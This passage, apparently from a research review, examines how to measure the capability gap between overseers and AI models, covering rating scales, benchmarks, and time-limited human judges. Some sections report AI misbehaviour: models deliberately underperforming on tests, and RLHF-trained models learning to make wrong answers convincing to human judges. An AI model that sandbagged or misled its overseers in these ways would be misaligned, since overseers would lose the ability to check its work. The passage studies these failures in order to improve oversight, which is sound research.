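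Jo and Wilson (2026), in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, trace the problem to item response models' assumption that errors are random and independent once ability and question difficulty are accounted for. They consider this assumption somewhat reasonable for people but systematically false for current AI systems, whose answers shift with the wording of a question, its formatting, the surrounding conversation and the settings used to generate text. Adding more questions averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a shift caused by the format if every question has the same format. The standard error can then be tiny while the ability estimate is wrong for the setting where the model will work.

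### Checking the questions

Test designers have a standard check for questions that favour one group. To apply it here, researchers compare how often people and models of about the same overall ability get each question right. If the people get a question right 70% of the time and the models 40%, the question favours people. Researchers can drop it, or they can estimate its difficulty separately for people and models and use only the remaining questions to put the two groups on a common scale.

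It is sensible to check whether each question is equally hard for people and models, but the check requires many test-takers. A study needs answers from roughly 60 people and 60 models with ability close to the question's difficulty to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-unit difference in difficulty between the two groups. There may not be 60 suitable models, and models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so they don't count as independent test-takers.

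It also cannot distinguish an advantage that models have on every question from greater ability. And if a researcher removes every question on which people and models differ, the remaining test may give a clean comparison but no longer resemble the task. For oversight, the questions where models are unusually strong or weak may be the ones that matter.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues apply a similar check to test-takers, using a statistic from human testing that flags anyone who fails easy questions while passing hard ones. They aim to catch models that deliberately underperform, but it could also flag a model whose pattern of successes doesn't fit a scale built from human answers. Such a model has no meaningful position on that scale, however many questions it answers.

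### Describing what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating the difficulty of questions, instead of estimating it from test-takers' answers. Each rubric describes levels of one demand, from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. The researchers had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, and checked its ratings against human ones.

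A test-taker's ability on each scale is estimated from how its success rate falls as the demand on that scale rises. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is predicted to fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. Adding another test-taker doesn't change anyone else's results, whereas in a fitted item response model it can change the estimated difficulty of every question.

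This addresses the dependence on who took the test and, in part, on the mix of questions. If models are weak at one kind of problem, the weakness shows up on the scale for that kind of problem instead of lowering an average. Zhou and colleagues found that the demand levels predicted 15 language models' success on individual questions, including questions from new benchmarks, better than the black-box methods they compared.

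The drawback is that a capability gap becomes 18 gaps, one for each scale. An experimenter who wants a single horizontal axis must choose one scale or decide how to weight them all, and that choice could change which party is ahead. The rubrics also describe demands in terms that people find meaningful, and a level 4 demand may not be equally hard for a person and a model. Testing this requires giving people the same questions as the models.

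### A unit in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) proposes a more ambitious test, scored in bits on a scale with a true zero. Test-takers have to continue a sequence. One sequence begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" and lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy.

The difficulty of a sequence is the cost of the cheapest hint that lets a fixed language model, the *reference model*, continue it correctly:

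difficulty = −log₂(probability of the hint) + log₂(tokens used)

The reference model assigns the hint a probability based on the start of the sequence. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits to the difficulty. If the reference model then uses 256 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes), that adds 8 more, for a total of 18. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching for the answer by trying likely hints first. A sequence that the reference model can continue without a hint has only the few bits of difficulty that come from the tokens. The measured difficulty is an upper limit because a search may miss the hint that gives the lowest total.

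The main version of the test had 51 questions, each with a difficulty in bits measured using the small open model Qwen3-14B. Twelve other models took the test, and they succeeded less often on questions with more bits (a rank correlation of −0.79). A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%.

To test whether the scale has a true zero, Hernández-Orallo repeated the process with two other reference models. Kelvin and Rankine temperatures are proportional because both scales start at absolute zero, while Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ by an offset. Abilities measured with different reference models were roughly proportional. The offsets were at most 7 bits and could be due to chance.

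| Reference model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 160 bits | 87 bits | 1.8 | 73 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 152 bits | 78 bits | 1.9 | 74 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 239 bits | 121 bits | 2.0 | 118 bits |

The ratio is fairly stable, but the gap in bits isn't. Qwen3-8B needs more bits to describe the same sequences, so its bits are effectively smaller units. Two oversight studies could compare gaps in bits only if they used the same reference model or knew the conversion rate between their models. The figure of 239 is also an extrapolation, since the hardest question that could be measured with Qwen3-8B came to 190 bits.

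The evidence for a common zero is encouraging but limited. It comes from twelve models, two of which had abilities near zero under every reference model, which helped keep the line near the origin. The curve fits also included artificial data points with perfect success at zero bits, which may have made a common zero easier to find.

The larger gap in the evidence for comparing overseers with models is that no people took the test. A reference model trained on vast amounts of text may assign only a few bits to a hint that would never occur to most people. Until people answer the same sequences, nobody knows whether 100 bits is a similar obstacle for a person and a model.

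### Solving, judging and the top of the scale

All these scores measure how well someone solves problems, but oversight depends on judging solutions. The scores may therefore misplace an overseer who is better at one than the other on the curve, even if the scale itself is sound. For example, a person's Codeforces rating is little direct evidence of whether they would notice a subtle flaw in a program written by a model.

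Researchers could use the same mathematics for judging. Each "question" would be an answer from the overseen model, and a correct response would be the right verdict on it. Model judges and people, with or without time pressure, could all check the same answers and have their judging abilities placed on one scale. An answer's difficulty would measure how hard it is to judge, and the average difficulty of a model's answers would serve as that model's rating. This method is close to the task-specific rating and has the same limits, but it lets judges share a fixed set of answers.

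Human answers also stop being informative at the top of the scale, where models outperform every available person. Oversight research is ultimately about these models. If nobody solves a problem, the data show only that it is hard. Similarly, when a model finishes first in every contest, the results set a lower limit on its rating but no upper limit.

Researchers can extend a fitted scale upwards in steps. People and weaker models share some questions, and the weaker models share harder questions with stronger ones. Each link adds error, so four links with independent errors of 0.3 units give a total error of 0.6. More importantly, the upper steps contain no people. They show how far one model is ahead of another on questions chosen for models, and researchers have to assume that those units equal the ones that separate a novice from an expert lower down.

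Hernández-Orallo designed the bit scale partly to solve this problem, because a question's difficulty can be calculated before anyone has answered it. The hardest sequence was rated at 380 bits, but the fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, fell below a third at 190 bits. Only ten of the 51 questions were harder than that, so the upper half of the scale is sparsely covered. Difficulty in that half is based on a theory of search, and there is no human performance data to show what an extra 50 bits would mean for a person trying to oversee the model.

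## Can a general benchmark rating stand for the ability to oversee?

Ratings from one oversight task don't carry over to another, and a set of shared questions measures only what those questions cover. A *general rating* is one number meant to summarise a model's ability across many tasks. With one, researchers could express the gap between an overseer and the model it oversees as a single number, and compare how well different oversight methods work at that gap. They could also estimate how a new model would do before running any games, since leaderboards rate most major models soon after release.

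Engels and colleagues use a general rating in this way to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final model were 400 general points above the first overseer. With the best number of links for each game, the estimated success rate is 52% in Debate, 14% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and 9% in Wargames. A Debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so 52% is barely better than chance. Comparing the four games at the same gap requires a shared axis.

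### Votes between answers

The general rating in that study comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model's answers to the other's.

In September 2026, Arena rated Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Mistral Small, a small open model from early 2025, at 1274. By Elo's formula, people should still prefer the small model's answer about one time in five. The gap would probably be wider if visitors asked harder questions, because according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the 5.5% of prompts that count as expert-level separate the models more sharply.

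Voters also respond to things other than quality, such as an answer's length and formatting. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboard, can add a term for this to the formula:

log-odds that people prefer A = (A's rating − B's rating) / 173.7 + *c* × (difference in style)

The program estimates *c* along with the ratings, so votes won by style count towards *c* instead of the model's rating. In May 2026, Arena added similar terms for two more biases in votes from one part of the site. Voters there favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

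### One scale from many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the other widely used general rating, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is an item response model that uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula is the same as for single questions, except that it gives an expected score rather than the probability of a correct answer, and a benchmark's *slope* replaces a question's discrimination.

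The index had grown to 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current calculation, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, Epoch puts GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 (90% range 159 to 166).

A gap on this index does not correspond to a fixed difference in success rates, because benchmarks differ in slope. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

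| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The difference in log-odds is the gap multiplied by the slope, so a gap of ten index points means a difference of 0.8 on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. An oversight task would have its own slope, which researchers would have to measure.

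### From general ability to a particular task

Engels and colleagues propose a function that converts a general rating *g* into a task-specific rating *E*. It is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again:

- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is at or below *g*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is at or above *g*₂

The slope α is the number of task points gained for each general point between *g*₁ and *g*₂. Below *g*₁, a player is too weak for extra general ability to improve its performance on the task. Performance stops improving above *g*₂, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, whatever their other abilities. Overseers and overseen models have separate curves.

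Suppose that for judges on some task, *g*₁ is 1200, *g*₂ is 1350, α is 2 and ratings start at 0. The table compares three pairs of judges, and the general ratings within each pair differ by 200 points. The last column shows how often the stronger judge beats an opponent that the weaker judge beats half the time.

| General ratings | Task ratings | Task gap | Stronger judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
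| 1000 and 1200 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1300 and 1500 | 200 and 300 | 100 | 64% |
| 1175 and 1375 | 0 and 300 | 300 | 85% |

The same gap in general rating can thus matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where it falls. Its effect also varies between tasks, even if both judges are on the rising part: a gap of 200 general points becomes 100 task points when α is 0.5 and 300 when α is 1.5.

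All three parts of the curve appeared in the toy game of counting to 21. The weaker models were scattered around the line, and Engels and colleagues suggest that Arena ratings may partly reflect what people like rather than how intelligent the models are.

For the oversight games, they didn't assume that the data would cover the whole curve. They compared four shapes: a straight line, a line with a flat start, a line with a flat end, and the full function. They then chose the shape with the lowest value of the Akaike information criterion,

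AIC = 2(*k* − ln *L*)

where *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the probability of the data under the best fit. An extra parameter has to make the data at least 2.7 times more probable to be worth including. With only 13 or 14 models per game, a straight line may win simply because there are too few points to reveal a bend.

The straight part described Mafia reasonably well in both roles. In Debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat. An appendix to the paper describes the trends as similar across datasets, which doesn't fit the BoolQ result well. The flat line could mean that every judge was too weak, that every judge was already good enough, or that general ability doesn't help on these questions. Twenty questions is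 a small sample, but if the result holds, a judge's general rating would barely help predict how well it judges BoolQ debates.

The estimates for a 400-point gap also go well beyond the data. The 14 models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Arena, a span of 274 points, so a model 400 points above even the weakest of them would be stronger than any the study tested. For these estimates, Engels and colleagues assume that the lines never flatten, although their own function implies that the lines eventually will.

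### What earns a high Arena rating

An Arena rating measures how much people like a model's answers. It might be a fair guide to how persuasive an overseen model is, since answers that voters prefer may also persuade a judge. It is weaker evidence that a model can judge well, because Arena's visitors usually have no answer key and may vote for an answer that is confident but wrong.

Companies can also choose which results the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model on Arena and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but they support their criticism with data and an experiment.

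In the experiment, two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Luck alone has a modest effect. With errors of that size, the best of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. That could change a model's place on the leaderboard but would hardly matter for a 200-point capability gap. Larger gains require versions that really differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues simulated this too, but their figures are inconsistent. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

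Training on Arena data may distort a capability gap far more. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That is a gain of about 200 points by Elo's formula, but the extra data helped little on other tasks. A company that trained heavily on Arena data could therefore move its model far along the horizontal axis of an oversight curve without making it much better at anything an overseer has to worry about.

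Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several private versions. If a company then releases one, that version's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These votes should remove the effect of a lucky score, but they won't correct for a company choosing or training a model to suit Arena's voters.

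### Which benchmarks count

The Epoch index avoids the problem of taste because most benchmarks have right answers, but the choice of benchmarks determines what "general" means. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

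A single number also doesn't show how companies' models differ. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than their index values predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If a study used a Claude model to oversee a Gemini model, the gap on the index would probably understate the overseer's ability when checking code and overstate it when checking claims about photographs.

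Epoch AI partly solves this problem with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160. The software index would suit a study of code review better than the general index, but researchers could then no longer compare the results with those of a study of debates about short stories.

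Companies can tune models to benchmarks as well as to Arena. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open models tune to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index overstates those models' capabilities, and in oversight experiments with a small open model as the judge and a leading commercial model as the debater, the true capability gap would be larger than the measured one.

Both ratings also mostly reward producing good answers. As Kong and colleagues found with mathematical proofs, the models best at producing answers are often not the best at checking them.

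### Where would a person go?

People take part in Arena as voters, so they have no ratings there. To get a rating, a person would have to write answers that compete with the models' answers. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If each answer took ten minutes, 1,000 answers would take about 167 hours.

An experimenter could reduce the work by having the person answer 100 prompts and pairing each answer with one from each of ten models. That would take about 17 hours of writing and still produce 1,000 votes, though the rating would depend heavily on those 100 prompts. Voters might also recognise the human answers and favour or penalise them for being human. The rating would measure how much voters like the person's writing, which says little about whether the person can spot a false argument.

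The Epoch index is a more practical option. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to estimate ability from scores near the extremes. A person would need to meet the same condition. The experimenter could keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes estimated from models, then use the formula to find the capability that best fits the person's scores.

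Sampling error would be tolerable and would not be the main obstacle. If a person answered half of 50 questions correctly, the standard error would be about 3.5 index points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 1.3 on one with ARC-AGI's. By comparison, GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are 36 points apart.

Finding suitable benchmarks would be harder. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions are all similarly difficult is sensitive only to abilities near that difficulty. Epoch prefers benchmarks that current models have not yet mastered, and many of these require specialist knowledge. People without that knowledge might all score close to zero on them, even if they differed greatly in other abilities.

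People may also have a different pattern of strengths from AI models. Suppose someone scores 80% on ARC-AGI's puzzles and 20% on WeirdML's machine-learning problems. The ARC-AGI score corresponds to an index value of 152, above GPT-5, while the WeirdML score corresponds to 128, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No single index value would predict both scores well. Such scores are plausible for a bright person who has never trained a neural network.

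Time limits create another difficulty. Someone who gets five minutes with a long story will probably judge answers about it less well than if they get ten. A general rating would put both results at the same point on the horizontal axis, because the person's general ability is the same. The experimenter could also limit the person's time on the benchmarks, but there is no obvious way to decide how many minutes per physics question are equivalent to five minutes with a story.

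### The case for a broad rating

The best argument for a general rating is that future overseers will probably be behind the models they oversee in many ways at once. A person overseeing a much stronger model may know less, reason less well, work more slowly and miss more details. Cutting a judge's reading time reproduces only part of that disadvantage, and hiding the text from the judge reproduces a different part. A small model judging a large one is behind in most of these ways, and a general rating is meant to measure the whole difference.

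Evidence also suggests that the Epoch index captures something beyond its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used it to predict models' *time horizons*, the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Eighteen individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and the median one explained 62%. Six did better than the index, but each had data on 13 models or fewer.

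This is good evidence that a broad rating is more useful than a typical single test for comparing models. It is weaker evidence about oversight, which the study didn't test, and it doesn't cover people. The models also differed enormously in ability, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. A general rating is probably less reliable for comparing two models a few points apart than for comparing GPT-4 with a model released three years later.

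An experimenter could keep the general axis for models and place people on it by their results on the oversight task. Suppose people earn a task rating of 100 in the earlier example, where the curve starts to rise at 1200 and α is 2. They judge as well as a model with a general rating of 1250, so 1250 is their *model-equivalent rating* on that task. An error of 35 task points, typical of 100 evenly matched games, would become about 17 general points, or 70 if α were 0.5. The method fails on the flat parts of the curve, because people with a task rating of 300 would match every model from 1350 upwards.

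The experimenter could then repeat the measurement with the same people on a different oversight task. If their rating was again near 1250, that would be some reason to treat 1250 as their general rating. If it was 1450, the 200-point difference would be as large as many of the gaps the axis is supposed to measure.

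## How much skill does a time limit take from a judge?

A model-equivalent rating describes a person's skill in terms of models. Researchers can also describe a model's skill in terms of people, with working time as the unit. People usually judge better when they have longer, so an experimenter can test a person under several time limits and draw an *accuracy-time curve*. A model's *time-equivalent skill* is the working time at which an unaided person matches the model's accuracy on the same task. (A time horizon, by contrast, measures the length of tasks.)

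Suppose one person judges many similar answers under different limits. The last column converts each gain in accuracy into Elo points.

| Time limit | Correct verdicts | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% | |
| 8 minutes | 60% | 70 points |
| 32 minutes | 68% | 61 points |
| 128 minutes | 72% | 33 points |
| None | 74% | 18 points |

A model that gives the correct verdict 68% of the time is as accurate as this person is after 32 minutes of work. A model at 80% has no time equivalent, because the person's accuracy levels off at 74%. If someone lacks the knowledge a task requires, extra hours of looking at the answer won't supply it.

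Estimates also become very imprecise near the ceiling. If the model's 68% comes from 100 verdicts, its standard error is about 4.7 percentage points. Scores one standard error below and above 68% correspond to about 14 minutes and more than two hours. The same error matters less at lower scores, where accuracy rises faster. A score of 55% corresponds to about 4 minutes, and moving one standard error down or up changes that to 2 or 8 minutes.

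Oversight researchers create a *time-limited judge* by giving a capable person only eight minutes and treating them as a stand-in for someone who would score 60% however long they had. This assumes that the hurried person makes roughly the same mistakes as the weaker one. To measure the capability gap the limit creates, the researchers also have to know how much skill it removes.

### What a minute is worth in chess

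Chess has the best data on how time limits affect skill because chess servers record players' ratings and clocks. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied millions of positions with six or fewer pieces on the board. Computers have solved all such positions, so we know for certain which moves are blunders, meaning moves that throw away a win or a draw.

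In games with three minutes per player, blunders became much more common as the clock approached zero, but extra time made little difference once a player had more than about 10 seconds left for the rest of the game. The position itself mattered far more. Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict blunders, using data where guessing would be right half the time. The program was right 75% of the time when told how many of the available moves were blunders and how many traps lay one move further on, 55% when given the players' ratings, and 53% when given the time left.

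In fairly safe positions, chess players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left blundered less often than players rated 1800 did in dangerous positions with 42 to 58 seconds left. If judging works similarly, a judge's accuracy could depend more on which answers they have to check than on the time limit.

Anderson and colleagues also found that extra time cut stronger players' blunder rates by a larger proportion. Whether this means that extra time helped them more depends on the unit. If extra time cuts a strong player's blunder rate from 10% to 5% and a weak player's from 20% to 14%, the strong player improves more in log-odds (0.75 against 0.43) but less in percentage points (5 against 6).

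One reason for the difference may be that strong players use their time better. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined over 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where a deeper search led a chess program to a better move. This tendency was more pronounced among stronger players.

A few figures give the value of time in Elo points. On the chess site Lichess, players in some tournaments can choose to halve their own clock before a game. *Fair time handicaps*, an amateur analysis, took tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player did this and compared the results with the predictions of Elo's formula. The figures for *engines*, the programs that play chess, are a rule of thumb rather than measurements. They come from Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking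 game that engines earn most elo*, a thread on a computer-chess forum.

| Player | Change | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| People rated 1500 to 2300 | 5 minutes per game to 2½ | 155 |
| People rated 1500 to 2300 | 3 minutes per game to 1½ | 168 |
| People rated 1500 to 2300 | 1 minute per game to ½ | 293 |
| Engines in the past | Half the speed | About 70 |
| Top engines today | Half the speed | Almost 0 |

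A player who halves their own five-minute clock against an equal opponent should therefore expect to lose about 71% of the points. The human figures are rough because players chose the handicap themselves, and may have done so when they felt confident or didn't care much about the result. In the shortest games, some of the loss presumably comes from running out of time to make moves.

Halving the clock can cause losses this large even if, as Anderson and colleagues found, time hardly matters above 10 seconds. It affects every move of the game, including the complicated ones in the middle, and brings the last 10 seconds sooner. Small losses on each move can add up to a large difference in results.

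The near-zero figure for top engines can't hold at every speed. As one reply in the thread pointed out, if halving an engine's time never weakened its play, its owner could keep halving it indefinitely. The gain from extra time disappears only once an engine has enough time to play almost perfectly. At that point the engine has little left to improve, unlike the person who levels off at 74% and still gets about a quarter of the answers wrong.

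Very strong human players also play worse when they have to hurry. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared the same 20 grandmasters in slow games, with about 3 minutes per move, and fast games, with 7.5 seconds. The share of moves that a chess program could improve on rose from 20% to 27%, and the average mistake grew from about 1 pawn's worth of advantage to about 1.5. The expected loss per move, which combines the two, almost doubled from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns. Of the 20 players, 18 did worse in the fast games.

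The result contradicts the theory that experts mainly recognise good moves at a glance and therefore lose little when they have to hurry. Vidulich and Tsang discuss an older experiment that is poor evidence for the theory. Three masters were unaffected by fast play while three weaker players got worse, but the experiment's measure of move quality did not distinguish the two groups even in slow games. They also cite a study in which players' ranks in fast tournaments accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their ranks by normal rating. Time pressure apparently makes players worse without changing their order very much.

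Judges who are better without a time limit will probably still be better with one, which is moderately good news for experiments with time-limited judges. But we can't assume that each minute taken away lowers skill by a fixed amount. In chess, the amount depends on the player, the position and how much time the player had to begin with.

### Time allowed and time taken

To draw an accuracy-time curve, an experimenter has to set the time limits and assign them at random. If people choose how long to take, extra time can appear to make their decisions worse. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found that professional chess players' faster moves were better than their slower ones, across more than 80,000 moves. A likely reason is that people move quickly when they can see the right move and slowly when they can't. Among moves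 that took equally long, players with less time left on the clock chose worse ones.

Oversight data can mislead in the same way. *Confirmation bias* includes a reanalysis of the exam-question results from Bowman and colleagues' trial. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly than people who stopped after one. Long conversations may have confused them, but they may also have talked longer about questions they found hard.

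A judge who trusts the work may also use less than the full time limit. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers could look up source material before approving a draft. When the experimenters correctly told them that 30% of drafts had errors, every review included at least one lookup and no wrong figure got through. When the experimenters said 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and 22.5% of the finished documents contained a wrong figure. The reviewers could still catch the errors, since they corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it.

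Human judges might react the same way to a model with a good reputation. If so, an experimenter who reports only the time limit would overstate how much checking the judges did.

### Two experiments with hurried judges

Bowman and colleagues' story task had a five-minute limit, although a story of that length normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. When time ran out, the website submitted whatever answer the person had selected. Without help, the four people whose results counted scored 50% when the researchers combined their votes. An earlier study reported 94% for a group of readers without a time limit, a difference of about 460 Elo points.

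That is only a rough estimate of how much skill the limit took away, since the two groups were different people. The loss also varied between individuals. The person whom Bowman and colleagues excluded from the story task was about 370 points ahead of the others under the same limit. The researchers thought this person was unusually good at speed-reading, so the five-minute limit may have made little difference to them.

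The limit also seems to have changed how people used the model. On the exam questions, participants restarted the conversation about twice per question to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the timed stories, they did so only about once every ten questions, and Bowman and colleagues suspect that the time limit was a large part of the reason. Instead, they asked the model for quotations and searched the story for keywords. A judge who had plenty of time but was weak for some other reason could still have cross-examined the model, so the experiment tested a somewhat different oversight method from the one such a judge would use.

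Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, kept the time limit fixed and changed the overseen model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually with an automatic reward that imitates their approval. The researchers trained small language models this way and had people judge the models' answers from before and after the training. On story questions with two possible answers, 35 people had three minutes per verdict. On programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases.

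| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments on the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' answers, but it made the wrong ones much more convincing. In the first row, people ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions where random guessing would be wrong half the time. That score doesn't correspond to any amount of working time, because a person with no time at all could guess and do better on average.

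The judges used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the training, and their average time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. The same person with the same number of minutes judged less accurately when facing a more persuasive model. A judge's time-equivalent skill must therefore be stated for a particular overseen model as well as a particular task.

Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task and did not compare stronger and weaker judges, so their results don't show how much another ten minutes would have helped. More time would probably have helped with the stories, where the models sometimes invented evidence that a patient reader could check against the text. It might have helped less with the programs, because judges tended to write a few simple tests, which the trained model's faulty programs often passed. Extra time would help there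 only if the judges used it to write different kinds of tests.

### Does a hurried expert resemble an unhurried novice?

Two judges can have the same overall accuracy and still catch different errors. In the invented example below, half of a model's errors require background knowledge to notice, and the other half require checking every line.

| | Knowledge errors caught | Line-by-line errors caught | All errors caught |
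|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with 2 minutes | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Novice with an hour | 30% | 90% | 60% |

On this model, the hurried expert is a perfect substitute for the novice. But if a newer model made few careless slips, so that 80% of its errors required knowledge to notice, the hurried expert would catch 78% of all its errors and the novice 42%. An experimenter who used hurried experts to stand in for novices would then greatly overestimate how well novices could oversee the newer model.

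The example exaggerates a real asymmetry. A time limit leaves a judge less time to read and check, but it doesn't remove what they already know. Prior knowledge may have mattered even in experiments that weren't about time pressure. *Confirmation bias* concludes that Bowman and colleagues' encouraging results were probably due in part to people knowing things the model didn't. People will have less of this advantage over models that know more. Hurried experts keep more of it than ordinary people do, so experiments that rely on hurried experts may overstate how well an oversight method will work with later models.

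Some of the best evidence on hurried experts comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. The participants saw 20 images without help and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI system's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
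|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The 10-second countdown had a modest effect on accuracy, which was only just statistically significant without the AI and not significant with it. The countdown also made the experts rely more on the AI's estimate, increasing the weight they gave it by about 0.06. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the participants into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Each step down in experience went with an increase of the same size, so on this one measure the time limit was equivalent to losing one band of experience.

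That is some support for using hurried experts as stand-ins, but only across a narrow range of skill. Almost everyone in the study was a qualified pathologist, so it can't show whether a hurried pathologist resembles a member of the public. Two groups that rely on the AI to a similar degree may also make different mistakes.

An earlier analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), suggests that time pressure changes why pathologists rely on AI advice. Without time pressure, they gave more weight to advice close to their own first estimate, a form of confirmation bias. Under time pressure, this bias weakened but overall reliance on the AI increased, so they may have been accepting advice whether or not it agreed with their own estimate. For an oversight experiment, this change could matter more than a small drop in accuracy, because a method designed to counter one bias may not work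 against the other.

Many researchers consider it established that people rely more on tools when they are hurried. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this effect to test a new measure of reliance on AI. In the test, 20 people get one hour for a programming task and 20 get four, and if the measure works, it should be higher for the one-hour group. But Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation less when time was short. The direction of the effect may depend on whether using the tool saves time or takes extra time.

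Haste can also make experts more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they have more experience but search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Rejected inventors usually object and successful ones don't, which may be why examiners in a hurry tend to approve. A novice with plenty of time doesn't have this reason to be lenient.

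Together, these studies don't support treating a hurried expert as a weaker judge in general. The hurried expert knows more than a novice, checks less, and may rely on the model for different reasons. Researchers have to measure how closely the two match on each task.

### When a time limit is still a good tool

A time limit needs no justification as a stand-in if real overseers will be equally short of time. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a simple formula for how much review an organisation can afford:

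coverage = *C* / (*V* × *L*)

Here *V* is the number of AI outputs, *L* is the time a proper review of one output takes, and *C* is the total time reviewers have. If 1,000 reports arrive each month, a proper review takes 30 minutes, and the reviewers have 100 hours, coverage is 0.2. They can review a fifth of the reports properly or spend six minutes on each. If they do the latter, an experiment with a six-minute limit would reproduce their working conditions, and nobody would have to convert minutes into an estimate of skill.

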